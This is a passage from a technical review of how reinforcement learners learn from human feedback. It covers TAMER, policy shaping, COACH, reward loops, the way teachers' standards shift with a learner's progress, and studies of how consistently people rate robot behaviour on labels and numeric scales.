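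They built a reward model from the saved feedback of each of 19 people who had taught TAMER the Mountain Car task, then trained new learners on each model with different discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. These learners collected more reward than the near-sighted learners did, even though the car never reached the top of the hill.

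Those 19 people had been teaching a learner with a discount factor (γ) of 0, and they might have taught one that valued future reward differently. So Knox and Stone also had 42 people train a simulated robot live, on a grid of 30 tiles where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each teacher got a learner with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot learned to reach the goal. The rewards from 35 of the 42 teachers contained at least one positive circuit. Within each discount-factor group, the robots that never reached the goal had the teachers with the highest ratios of reward to punishment.

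Knox and Stone then changed the task so that it never ended. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start and carried on. In the example with tiles A and B, this makes going forward worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

compared with 5.26 for shuttling, so the loop is no longer attractive. The change worked with people too. In a new group of 107 teachers, robots with discounts from 0 to 0.99 did about equally well.

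Far-sighted learners also benefited from the change. Knox and Stone blocked the usual route of the robots that had learned the task. Nine of the 19 with a discount of 0.99 found another way to the goal, but none of those with a discount below 0.9 did. The near-sighted robots had learned which moves their teachers liked, and some of the far-sighted ones had also learned where they were supposed to go.

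This solution only works if the learner can work out the consequences of its rewards everywhere at once. With 30 tiles, the program could recalculate the value of every tile about 40 times between moves. In a large task, it would have to concentrate on situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone tested a learner that did this, it took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the original. They attribute this to unvisited places starting with a value of zero, which makes places where the robot has already received praise look better, so it stays near them.

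They therefore recommended near-sighted learners for practical use and research on far-sighted learners in never-ending tasks. A near-sighted learner does better with human reward because it never adds up the rewards. But the teacher has to supply all the foresight and judge every kind of move the learner might need.

### TAMER: predict the judgment and act on it

TAMER, which always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, is the clearest example of a near-sighted learner. In its simplest form, it keeps an estimate H(s, a) of the feedback the teacher would give for each action in each state. When feedback h arrives, it corrects the estimate:

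H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [h − H(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning rule that Sophie used, but without the term for future reward, and α sets the size of each correction. In practice, TAMER fits a more general model, so feedback in one state also affects its predictions in similar states.

With α at 0.2, three rewards of +1 for stepping from A to B raise the estimate from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. More praise brings it closer to 1 but never above it. At B, the estimate for stepping to the goal also rises towards 1, while the estimate for stepping back stays at 0. The learner therefore goes to the goal, and the praise it could collect later at A doesn't affect that choice.

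TAMER would still have trouble with teachers like the 16 who rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path. If stepping back to A earns as much praise as stepping forward to the goal, the two estimates at B are equal, so the learner has no reason to prefer the goal. The rule also assumes that an action keeps earning about the same feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues dropped this assumption in their algorithm COACH.

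### Policy shaping: count the votes

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats each "right" or "wrong" as a vote on whether the action was good, instead of converting it into a reward. It assumes that the teacher votes correctly with probability C and that, before any votes, the action is equally likely to be good or bad.

Suppose an action has received p approvals and n disapprovals. If it is good, the probability of those votes is proportional to C^p × (1 − C)^n. If it is bad, the two exponents swap places. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the action is good, and everything except the difference d = p − n cancels out:

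P(good) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C at 0.8 and three more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. With three more disapprovals than approvals, it is about 0.015. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the result is always 0.5. As with TAMER, more praise makes the learner more certain but can't make an action worth repeating for its own sake.

Policy shaping also lets the learner use a reward from the task itself, such as the score in a game. It multiplies the two sources together:

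P(choose a) ∝ P(a is best according to the game) × P(a is good according to the teacher)

For example, a learner's experience of the game might favour left over right by 0.6 to 0.4. The teacher has approved of right three times and hasn't commented on left. Multiplying the learner's preferences by the weights from the teacher's feedback gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.985 = 0.39 for right, so the learner now chooses right about 57% of the time. The teacher's influence depends on how much evidence the votes contain, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many points an approval is worth.

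Griffith and colleagues compared policy shaping with reward shaping, which adds a bonus or penalty to the game's reward, and with two other methods that start by turning feedback into a number. They used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and a simulated teacher, which let them control how often the teacher gave feedback and how often it was right. When the teacher always responded and was always right, policy shaping was clearly the best method in both games.

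When the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping was the best method in Frogger, but two of the others beat it in Pac-Man. Reward shaping also had the loop problem in both games. In Frogger, bonuses larger than 1 could trap the learner in endless loops when feedback was rare or unreliable, so the researchers had to keep the bonuses small. In Pac-Man, the learner went back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

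### Policy shaping with real teachers

Human teachers may not make mistakes at random, as simulated teachers do. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 volunteers watch recorded games of Pac-Man and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move, so it was clear which action each press was about. The researchers set C to 0.7 and let a learner play 1,000 games, learning from both the recorded judgments and the game's score.

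They also tested whether instructions changed the quality of the feedback. Everyone first judged the games without being told what silence would mean, then judged mirror images of the same games after being told. Thirteen people heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 heard that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The table gives the learner's average score over the 1,000 games on two different boards.

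| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, silence not explained | 462 | 413 |
| People, told silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| People, told silence means it could do better | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best, but people's feedback was more useful. The simulated teacher's feedback was based on a single winning strategy, so it marked every other move as wrong, even moves that belonged to another winning strategy. People recognized several good strategies. Because the simulated teacher is a weak standard, comparing people's feedback with no teacher is more informative. In that comparison, people's judgments raised the average score by 36 points on one board and 59 on the other.

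The study shows that ordinary people's approval and disapproval are accurate enough for policy shaping to use, but not that policy shaping uses them better than a reward maximizer would, because the researchers didn't train one on the same judgments. The game's own reward also gave the learner a reason to finish, with 500 points for winning and a small penalty for every step. Without that reward, policy shaping would have the same difficulty as TAMER when a teacher approves of every step on the path, because it would rate forward and backward moves as equally good.

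### Could teachers learn to give proper rewards?

One objection is that neither Ho and colleagues nor Knox and Stone told the teachers that the learner would try to collect as much reward as possible. A teacher who knew this might punish backward steps or save the reward for the end, which worked for Ho and colleagues' simulated teachers. Ho and colleagues leave open whether some situations could prompt people to teach this way.

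There is some evidence that people can adapt without any explanation. In Knox and Stone's live experiment, most teachers of the two most far-sighted types of learner gave more punishment than reward, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. One teacher in another group noticed that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment seemed to work.

But this adaptation was often not enough, since half of the teachers who gave mostly punishment still created positive circuits. Punishing everything can work if reaching the goal is the only way to end the task, because the robot then learns to finish quickly. If the task can also end in failure, for example by falling into a pit, the robot may learn to do that instead.

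Telling people to reward only the goal would be simple and would remove the loops, but it would also lose most of the benefit of having a teacher, because the learner would have to find the goal by chance before getting any useful feedback. Rewarding progress safely would require a stricter rule. Griffith and colleagues note that extra rewards must be "potential-based", which means giving every position a score and rewarding only changes in that score. If A scores 0 and B scores 1, then with a discount of 0.9 a step from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and a step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Because the second reward comes a step later, it is discounted to −0.9, and the round trip earns zero in total.

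This is easy with two tiles. In a real task, the teacher would need a consistent score for every situation and would have to take back earlier praise in full whenever the learner undid its progress. Cederborg and colleagues argue that this would require people to keep track of an enormous amount of information. Knowing the theory may not be enough, since Ho and colleagues describe positive reward cycles as a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

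Of the studies here, Cederborg and colleagues' comes closest to testing whether it helps to explain the learner to its teachers, although their instructions concerned silence, not reward. People gave less useful feedback after being told that silence would count as approval. A clear explanation and some practice might still lead people to give good rewards in a small task with an obvious end. For larger tasks, it is probably easier to change how the learner interprets praise than to change how people give it.

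## How the learner's progress changes the reward it gets

TAMER, SABL and the policy shaping of Griffith and colleagues all assume that a teacher judges an action the same way however well the learner has been behaving. Early evidence suggested that this was wrong. Cobot's users sent fewer rewards as the program improved, and Ho and colleagues' teachers slowly cut their praise for correct steps. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue might also explain these declines, so in 2017 they reported an experiment whose result fatigue could not explain.

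### One step, three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each person that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each behaviour. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles. Alright dogs avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. Good dogs took the shortest route that avoided green.

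After every move, the teacher set a slider that started in the middle. Its labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, and the researchers recorded each setting as a number from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0. Each teacher watched three walks by a dog that followed a script and ignored the feedback. On the first two walks, one group of teachers saw a dog that performed badly, another saw one that did alright, and the rest saw one that did well. On the third, every dog took the alright route, so all the teachers judged the same step to the left.

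| First two walks | Mean feedback on the step | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

Teachers whose dog had been bad tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. The groups differed significantly (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the first group differed from each of the others, which did not clearly differ from one another.

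All three groups had done the same amount of work, so fatigue can't explain the difference. Ignorance of the better route can't explain it either, because everyone had seen a dog perform well.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the learner's history affects feedback than that improvement makes feedback positive. In the bad-dog group, the mean is so far below the median that some teachers must have punished the step, and a two-sided test against zero would give a p-value of about 0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues also don't say how many people took part.

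The design has other limits. It tested a single step on one small grid, and calling the dogs bad, alright or good may have encouraged people to judge them by comparison. Irritation at dogs that didn't respond could also have affected the scores. A teacher with an alright dog may already have punished the step to the left twice without effect, then punished it more harshly the third time.

### Why the advantage describes good teaching

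MacGlashan and colleagues argue that changing feedback like this is good teaching, and that professional animal trainers learn to do it. Trainers gradually reduce their praise for an action as the learner adopts it, which saves them effort and lets training give way gradually to ordinary use. They scale feedback to the size of an improvement, so the learner can tell what matters most. They also reward a half-right action until the learner has improved, then discourage it in favour of a better one. The researchers call this last strategy policy shaping, which is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' algorithm of the same name.

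A teacher whose feedback matched the advantage would do all of these things. Suppose a learner has three possible actions, with action values of 2, 5 and 10, and that these values stay the same as its habits change. If it nearly always takes one action, the value of the state is roughly the value of that action. Subtracting it from each action value gives the advantages:

| Learner's habit | Worst action (2) | Middle action (5) | Best action (10) |
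|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | +3 | +8 |
| Takes the middle action | −3 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | −8 | −5 | 0 |

While the learner habitually takes the worst action, the middle action earns +3 and the best earns +8, so a bigger improvement gets more praise. Once the learner habitually takes the best action, the middle one earns −5 instead. Praise for the best action also shrinks by itself as the learner improves. If the learner takes the best action half the time and the worst action otherwise, the state is worth 6 and the best action earns +4. When it takes the best action 90% of the time, the state is worth 9.2 and the best action earns +0.8.

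### COACH: the teacher as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, to learn from this kind of feedback. An ordinary actor-critic program has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value V of each state and checks whether each step went better or worse than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward and s′ is the state the action led to. If the critic's values are accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. COACH has no critic and uses the teacher's feedback in place of δ.

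The reason this can work lies in a standard result about how to improve a policy. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and the direction that most quickly increases its expected return ρ is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

The weight d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The term ∇π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely. The formula therefore raises the probability of each action in proportion to its value.

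A learner sees only one action at a time, so COACH makes a small update after each one:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here f is the teacher's feedback, and α sets the size of the update. Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for how often the learner tries each action. Without it, an action the learner takes 90% of the time would have nine times as much influence as an equally good one it takes 10% of the time.

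The formula for ∇ρ uses the action value Q, but the advantage can replace it. The action probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the total of the others. If the teacher adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state, the effects of that amount cancel out on average. A teacher could score the three actions 2, 5 and 10, or 0, +3 and +8, and the policy would move in the same direction on average.

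This also means that a teacher can be too harsh or too generous without misleading COACH, as long as the bias is the same for every action in a state and COACH applies each piece of feedback only to the action it was about. In practice, COACH spreads feedback over several actions, so excess praise can reward earlier actions for leading to states where the teacher is generous.

COACH spreads feedback because people react late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The program first matches each signal to the action taken d steps earlier. In the robot trials, d was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The program also keeps an eligibility trace e, which is a fading record of recent actions:

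e ← λe + ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

In the first line, a is the action from d steps ago, and λ controls how quickly the record fades. The robot's teacher had three buttons, worth +1, −1 and +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in less than half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999 and the share took almost four minutes to halve, so that button rewarded nearly everything the robot had done recently.

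### What the convergence result assumes

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. They assume that the teacher's feedback equals, on average, the action value or the advantage under the learner's current policy. They acknowledge that a teacher would have to "peer inside" the learner to give such feedback. Real teachers can only estimate the policy from the learner's behavior.

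*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* identifies another problem. COACH leaves out the discount factor γ, so it weights an update at the tenth step as heavily as one at the first. In the paper's example, going right is worth about 10 straight away, while going left is worth about 4 to a learner that ignores future reward and about 14 to one that counts it fully. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as though γ were 1, so it can choose left when the designer wanted a learner that gives future reward less weight.

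The paper's corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start. It provably converges when the feedback is a reward, an advantage, or 1 for right and 0 for wrong. But the proof for right-or-wrong feedback adds up approvals over an endless future, so it doesn't remove the danger of positive reward cycles in tasks where reaching the goal ends the praise.

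### Trials with simulated teachers and a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on a grid of 40 tiles, where the direct route to the goal crossed tiles the learner was supposed to avoid. They ran each combination of learner and simulated teacher 99 times.

| Simulated teacher's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden tiles | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
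| Task reward, plus +1 for each correct move | Failed, because it avoided finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage under the learner's current policy | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. Only COACH could also learn from the other two kinds, as long as it had an eligibility trace for the task reward. But the simulated teacher calculated the advantage exactly from the learner's policy, which a person can't do.

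The robot trials used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. A teacher used a games controller to train it in five behaviors involving a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder. Three were simple, such as following the ball, or approaching it when it was far away and backing off when it was near. The other two built on simpler ones. In one, the robot learned to approach the ball and then turn away, learned the same for the cylinder, and then had to travel back and forth between them. In the other, it learned to follow the ball, and the teacher used the ball to lure it to the cylinder.

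COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the simple ones but failed at both combinations. It tended to forget old lessons when the teacher moved on to new ones. After learning about the cylinder, for example, the robot had forgotten some of its training with the ball and drifted off course.

To show why, the researchers built a case in which praise reliably made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see the ball and move forward if it could see only the cylinder. The teacher first rewarded it for staying still near the ball with many rapid presses, which added up to a large signal, and then trained it to move toward the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the teacher rewarded it once, it moved forward.

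TAMER predicts how much feedback an action will earn, so a reward smaller than the prediction lowers the estimate for that action. Suppose the rapid presses had brought the estimate for staying still to 4, and the estimate for moving forward was 3. A single +1 would pull the estimate for staying still down toward 1, and once it fell below 3, the robot would move forward. A teacher who tapers off praise for a well-learned action can unintentionally cause the same kind of switch. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

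These trials show that COACH can work on a real robot, but they do not compare the algorithms fairly, because the only teacher was one of the researchers, who deliberately tapered praise and varied its strength. Learners that assume fixed standards can also do well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes work by Warnell and colleagues in which learners trained on human feedback with a version of TAMER outperformed their own trainers.

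### Why two buttons don't solve the problem

Offering teachers only "good" and "bad" doesn't avoid policy dependence, because the learner's progress can change the sign of feedback as well as its strength. Judging by the medians in the dog experiment, the typical teacher of a formerly bad dog would have pressed "good" for the step to the left, while the typical teacher in either of the other groups would have pressed "bad". Binary feedback also hides how much a teacher's standard has moved.

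This matters most when a program stores feedback and reuses it. In the three-action example, the learner might try the middle action mainly at the beginning, when it earns +3, and the best action mainly at the end, when it is already a habit and earns close to 0. A reward model fitted to those scores could rank the middle action above the best one, even though every score was accurate when the teacher gave it. COACH partly avoids this problem by using feedback as it arrives, but it loses the main practical benefit of a reward model, which can keep training the learner after the teacher has left.

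*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) interprets feedback in a way that is better suited to learning from old data. Its method, EXPAND, compares an action with the one the learner currently rates highest, instead of with the learner's average behaviour. "Good" then means that the action should be worth as much as the top-rated one. This works if teachers approve only correct actions. If a teacher says "good" to the middle action because it's an improvement, EXPAND will treat it as equal to the learner's top-rated action.

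### How closely feedback follows the advantage

The dog experiment shows that the advantage only approximates the feedback people give. For a dog that always takes the alright route, the step to the left is no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but teachers gave that step −18.3. The advantage should also have been lowest for the dogs that had been good, but their average feedback was, if anything, less harsh. Ho and colleagues found a departure from the advantage in the other direction, as their teachers still praised correct steps after seven perfect days. In both cases, people seem to have combined a judgment about improvement with a more stable view of right and wrong.

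That stable part can be large. In a study by Georgiou and colleagues, participants rated a robot's attempts to find three matching cards. Two facts about the current attempt explained, on average, 84% of the variation in each person's scores: how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution, and how many of the game's four matching rules the choice satisfied. Adding the robot's history could therefore improve the prediction only a little.

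But the study didn't test policy dependence directly, and it probably understates the effect. The researchers had told people that the robot would not adjust its behaviour during the session, so there was no learning to encourage. Also, more than half of the variation in the pooled scores came from the difference between correct and incorrect selections, and a correct selection would probably get a high score whatever had come before.

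People may also measure behaviour against the best possible policy rather than the learner's current one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a measure called regret fitted people's choices between two short stretches of behaviour better than total reward did. Regret adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. In the three-action example, the regrets are 8, 5 and 0, and they stay the same as the learner improves. This finding is compatible with the dog experiment, because choosing between two recorded stretches is a different task from encouraging a learner. Together, the results suggest that the standard people use depends on what they think they are being asked to do.

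Reactions can also weaken for reasons unrelated to the learner's skill. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) analysed the faces of 72 people playing *Space Invaders* with a robot. People reacted more visibly when the robot came over to help in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The robot helped less often in the later games, and the novelty may also have worn off. In a second dataset, 40 people became slightly less expressive over 24 actions by a robot photographer, though the trend was weak. A program that learned from smiles and frowns could mistake these weaker reactions for a change in its own performance.

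Even a teacher who tries to judge improvement has to know how the learner currently behaves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether users can tell if their feedback has improved a policy. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) observes that earlier studies measured how a robot's competence affects people's trust in it, but not the feedback they give.

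*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and finds that people judge whether a robot is learning mainly from how it behaves. In some of the studies the robot wasn't learning at all, but scripted movements and glances made it look responsive, and people adjusted their teaching to suit it. People can also miss real learning, since a robot may update its policy at every step before its behavior changes enough for the teacher to notice.

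Such mistakes could mislead COACH. In the three-action example, a teacher might think that the learner still usually takes the worst action when it now takes the best one 90% of the time. The teacher would give the middle action +3, but its true advantage is −4.2. COACH would then make the learner more likely to take the middle action, which is worse than what it usually does.

The largest recent dataset on how feedback changes during training comes from *GUIDE* (2024). People rated a learner continuously as it played by moving a mouse over a window. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed these ratings from 50 people across three games, including a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. They suspected that people reward a learner for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. For one person, they compared moments spread through each game with the most similar behaviour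 at least 100 time steps away. That person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour.

The differences in ratings could come from a rising standard or from inconsistency. If expectations rise, the later of two matching moments should usually get the lower rating, but Ji and Chen show only that the ratings differ. Each sample also contained just three camera images, so a learner exploring a corner for the first time could look the same as one returning to it for the fifth. A teacher would have good reason to rate those two moments differently.

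Their solution was to turn ratings from the same five-second window into comparisons instead of fitting a reward model to the raw ratings. This assumes that a person's standard hardly changes in five seconds. Learners did worse when the program compared ratings from across the whole session, which is some indirect evidence that standards drift. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the five-second comparisons beat the raw ratings in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse than the raw ratings in the treasure hunt. Using short windows can remove the effect of a slow change in standards, but it can't correct ratings that are careless from one moment to the next.

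## How steadily people use a number scale

Ji and Chen could not tell whether a teacher's ratings had changed because the learner had improved or because the teacher was inconsistent. Separating the two requires showing people exactly the same behaviour twice, which Yu and colleagues did when they compared good-or-bad labels with scores from 0 to 10. Psychologists had been running a simpler version of this experiment since the 1950s, using tones and lines instead of robots, and their results make it less surprising that scores are unsteady.

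### Judging one thing at a time

In a typical absolute identification experiment, a person hears one tone at a time and says which it was, from 1 for the lowest tone in the set to 10 for the highest. The experimenter then reveals the right answer. People are surprisingly bad at this task. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, credit the psychologist George Miller with drawing attention to this puzzle in 1956.

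Researchers measure performance in bits. Telling two equally likely tones apart without error takes one bit of information, four tones take two bits, and eight take three. As the set grows, the information in people's answers rises and then levels off. In two of the experiments that Stewart and colleagues collect, the limit for pitch was 2.3 bits, or about five tones. The limit was 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution and 1.5 for the strength of a smell, or about three levels each. Some judgments are easier, and one estimate for the angle of a line is as high as 4.5 bits. A scale from 0 to 10 has eleven options, so using all of them without error would take about 3.5 bits.

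People make these mistakes even though they can hear the difference between the tones. They can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when they hear only those two, but they confuse the same tones when they belong to a larger set. When experimenters spread the tones over a wider range, from 363 to 652 Hz instead of 420 to 563 Hz, people made almost as many mistakes as before.

Stewart and colleagues' explanation is that people don't consult a lasting inner scale. They compare each item with the one before it:

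answer = previous correct answer + judged difference + noise

People judge the difference as a number of steps up or down the scale, and they almost always get the direction right. In one of the researchers' own experiments, only 1.2% of answers went in the wrong direction. Judging the number of steps is harder, especially when many answers remain possible. After tone 4, a higher tone could be any of six, but after tone 6 it could be any of only four, so the model predicts more confusion after tone 4.

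In the model, earlier steps between tones also affect how people judge the current step. Suppose a person hears tones 2, 8 and 5. The last step is −3, and the one before it is +6. If a tenth of the earlier step is added to the current one, the judged difference is −3 + 0.6 = −2.4, and the answer is 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 instead of 5. That is too close to the previous tone, 8, and too far from the one before it, 2. Both errors occur in experiments. Stewart and colleagues know of no absolute identification experiment in which earlier items did not strongly affect the answers.

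Psychologists still disagree about the explanation. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* offers evidence against it from two experiments, and Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, accepts that the original model underestimates people's accuracy after a large jump. People may have some lasting memory of the scale and use it badly. Either way, the order in which a teacher sees a learner's actions is likely to affect the scores.

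Unlike the people in these experiments, teachers aren't told the correct score after each action, so their only reference point is their own last score. If that score was too high, the next may be too high as well. Robot behaviour also varies in many ways at once. This should make two clips easier to tell apart than two tones, but teachers have to combine speed, direction and success into a single number.

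Two-button feedback doesn't avoid these effects either. Stewart and Brown asked people to sort tones into two categories, low and high. People were accurate only when comparing a tone with the previous one settled the answer, for example when it was lower than a tone they already knew to be low. Anyone who could remember the boundary between the categories should have found the task trivial.

### How the rest of the set changes a score

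Scores also depend on what else a person has seen. According to range-frequency theory, people score an item partly by where it falls between the worst and best examples, and partly by how many of the other examples it ranks above.

Suppose a clip lies halfway between the worst and best behaviour a teacher has seen and is better than 80% of the clips so far. If the teacher weights the two equally, the clip scores (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65, or 6.5 out of 10. If the robot then improves until the same behaviour beats only 20% of recent clips, the score drops to 3.5, even though the teacher may not have raised any standard on purpose.

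An ordinary context effect, in which people judge each walk against earlier ones, could account for some of the policy-dependent feedback in MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment. Deliberate encouragement would also produce this pattern. The difference matters to a designer who hopes to remove the pattern with instructions, because people can stop encouraging the dog when told to more easily than they can forget its earlier walks.

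### Sensitive scores and consistent scores

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a related conclusion by imagining himself as the rater. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his AI control blog on Arbital, he writes that giving an action a score between 0 and 1 "feels really hard". His judgment depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and he often has no sense of how good an option is on its own.

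He then considers spreading the scores out so that options that differ in an important way get clearly different numbers. The scores have to be this sensitive because a learner that gets the same score for a slightly better action has no incentive to improve. But raters have to be more consistent to make finer distinctions.

For example, two answers might deserve 0.70 and 0.72 from a rater whose scores typically vary by about 0.1 from one occasion to the next. If the variation follows a bell curve, the worse answer gets the higher score about 44% of the time. To rank the two correctly 95% of the time, a designer would need to average about 135 scores for each. Rounding to the nearest tenth would make the rater steadier, since most scores would be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. But both answers would then have the same ideal score of 0.7, so the rater would have no reason to score the better one higher.

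Christiano expects comparisons to help most early in training, when all of a system's outputs are bad. A rater with a fixed standard would score them all near zero, where they are hard to tell apart. A rater who stretched the scale to fit them, as range-frequency theory predicts, could distinguish them well but would have to give the same outputs lower scores once the system improved. Christiano proposed asking raters which of two outputs is better, and he and his colleagues tested this in 2017.

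The argument is based on introspection rather than data, and it is strongest when the remaining improvements are small and the scores are few. When a robot is learning not to drop things, its attempts differ so much in quality that scores can vary a good deal without putting a success below a failure. Reward models also average over many similar examples, which reduces random variation even if no one scores the same example twice.

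### The same hundred clips twice

Yu and colleagues' robot had to reach for and press a green button. Each three-second clip showed a single move of four or five centimetres. A partly trained program chose the moves, and the robot succeeded in three of its six attempts. After 100 clips, the same 100 played again in the same order, unannounced. None of the three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand noticed the repetition.

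Yu and colleagues expected the 45 people who gave labels to be steadier than the 45 who gave scores from 0 to 10. They left negative numbers off the scale because a zero in the middle would have encouraged people to separate good from bad, giving the scores an unfair advantage.

The table shows how often people gave the same clip the same answer, and how often two answers would agree by chance if every option were equally likely. The last column is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), so 0% means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement.

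| Feedback | Agreement in the study | Agreement by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

Yu and colleagues found that exact scores were much less consistent than labels, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.775) when they counted scores within two points of each other as agreeing. They concluded that scores are not inherently a worse signal.

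A looser definition of agreement will always produce more of it, so the comparison has to account for chance. Two scores from 0 to 10 can combine in 121 ways. Only 11 of these are exact matches, but 49 are within two points, so random scores would agree this closely about 40% of the time. Two random label presses would match half the time. After correcting for chance, scores within two points look slightly better than labels.

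The correction wrongly assumes that teachers use all the options equally often. Someone who ignored the clips and picked at random from 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 would repeat their earlier score 20% of the time, come within one point of it 52% of the time and come within two points 76% of the time. These figures are very close to the real averages. Labels have the same problem, since someone who pressed "good" at random for 86% of the clips would match their earlier labels about 76% of the time.

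The teachers in Yu and colleagues' study were probably not guessing, since different teachers also showed some agreement on the same clips. But the percentages can't show how much of each teacher's consistency came from watching the robot. Estimating that would require calculating each teacher's chance rate from how often they used each number.

With a two-point tolerance, 5 and 7 count as the same score, so the scale has room for only four levels that are always distinct, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9. Four levels carry two bits of information, similar to the limits for tones and tastes. That is twice as much as a good-or-bad label carries, but much less than eleven options seem to offer. Even this tolerance was too narrow for 22% of the repeated scores, which differed by more than two points.

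### Drift over half an hour

Yu and colleagues found that 74 of the 90 people changed their average rating between the first and second halves of the session by more than 0.5 points for scores or 0.05 for labels. The average rose for 48 people and fell for 26. Random variation would leave a teacher's average about the same in both halves.

Some of this movement could be chance, particularly with labels. The typical labeller changed about 24 answers out of 100. If each change were equally likely to go either way, about three in ten labellers would still pass the threshold, but 33 of the 45 did. With scores, fewer than one person in ten would pass it through independent random variation, but 41 of 45 did. So people's standards seem to have moved in both formats.

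The robot's improvement can't explain this, because the clips were identical. The drift also doesn't look like that of a teacher who expects more as a learner gains experience, which would have pushed most averages down. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the robot to do well at such a simple task. Familiarity could also have made people more lenient, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

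A statistical test on each person's answers found a significant change between the two halves for 15 labellers and 27 scorers. Scorers didn't necessarily drift more, because the test is more likely to detect drift in scores than in labels. A small change in judgement can move a score from 6 to 7 but leave the label "good" unchanged.

### Differences between people

The researchers also compared each teacher with the 44 others who used the same format. On average, a labeller's answers differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the other labellers, and a scorer's answers differed significantly from those of 84.4% of the other scorers. Here too, the test can detect differences more easily in scores than in labels.

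The test compares how often people gave high and low scores overall, not how they scored particular clips. Two people who ranked every clip in the same order would look different if one mostly used 2 to 6 and the other 5 to 9. A designer could easily correct this by rescaling each person's scores. But two people who disagreed about every clip could look similar if one used each number as often as the other did.

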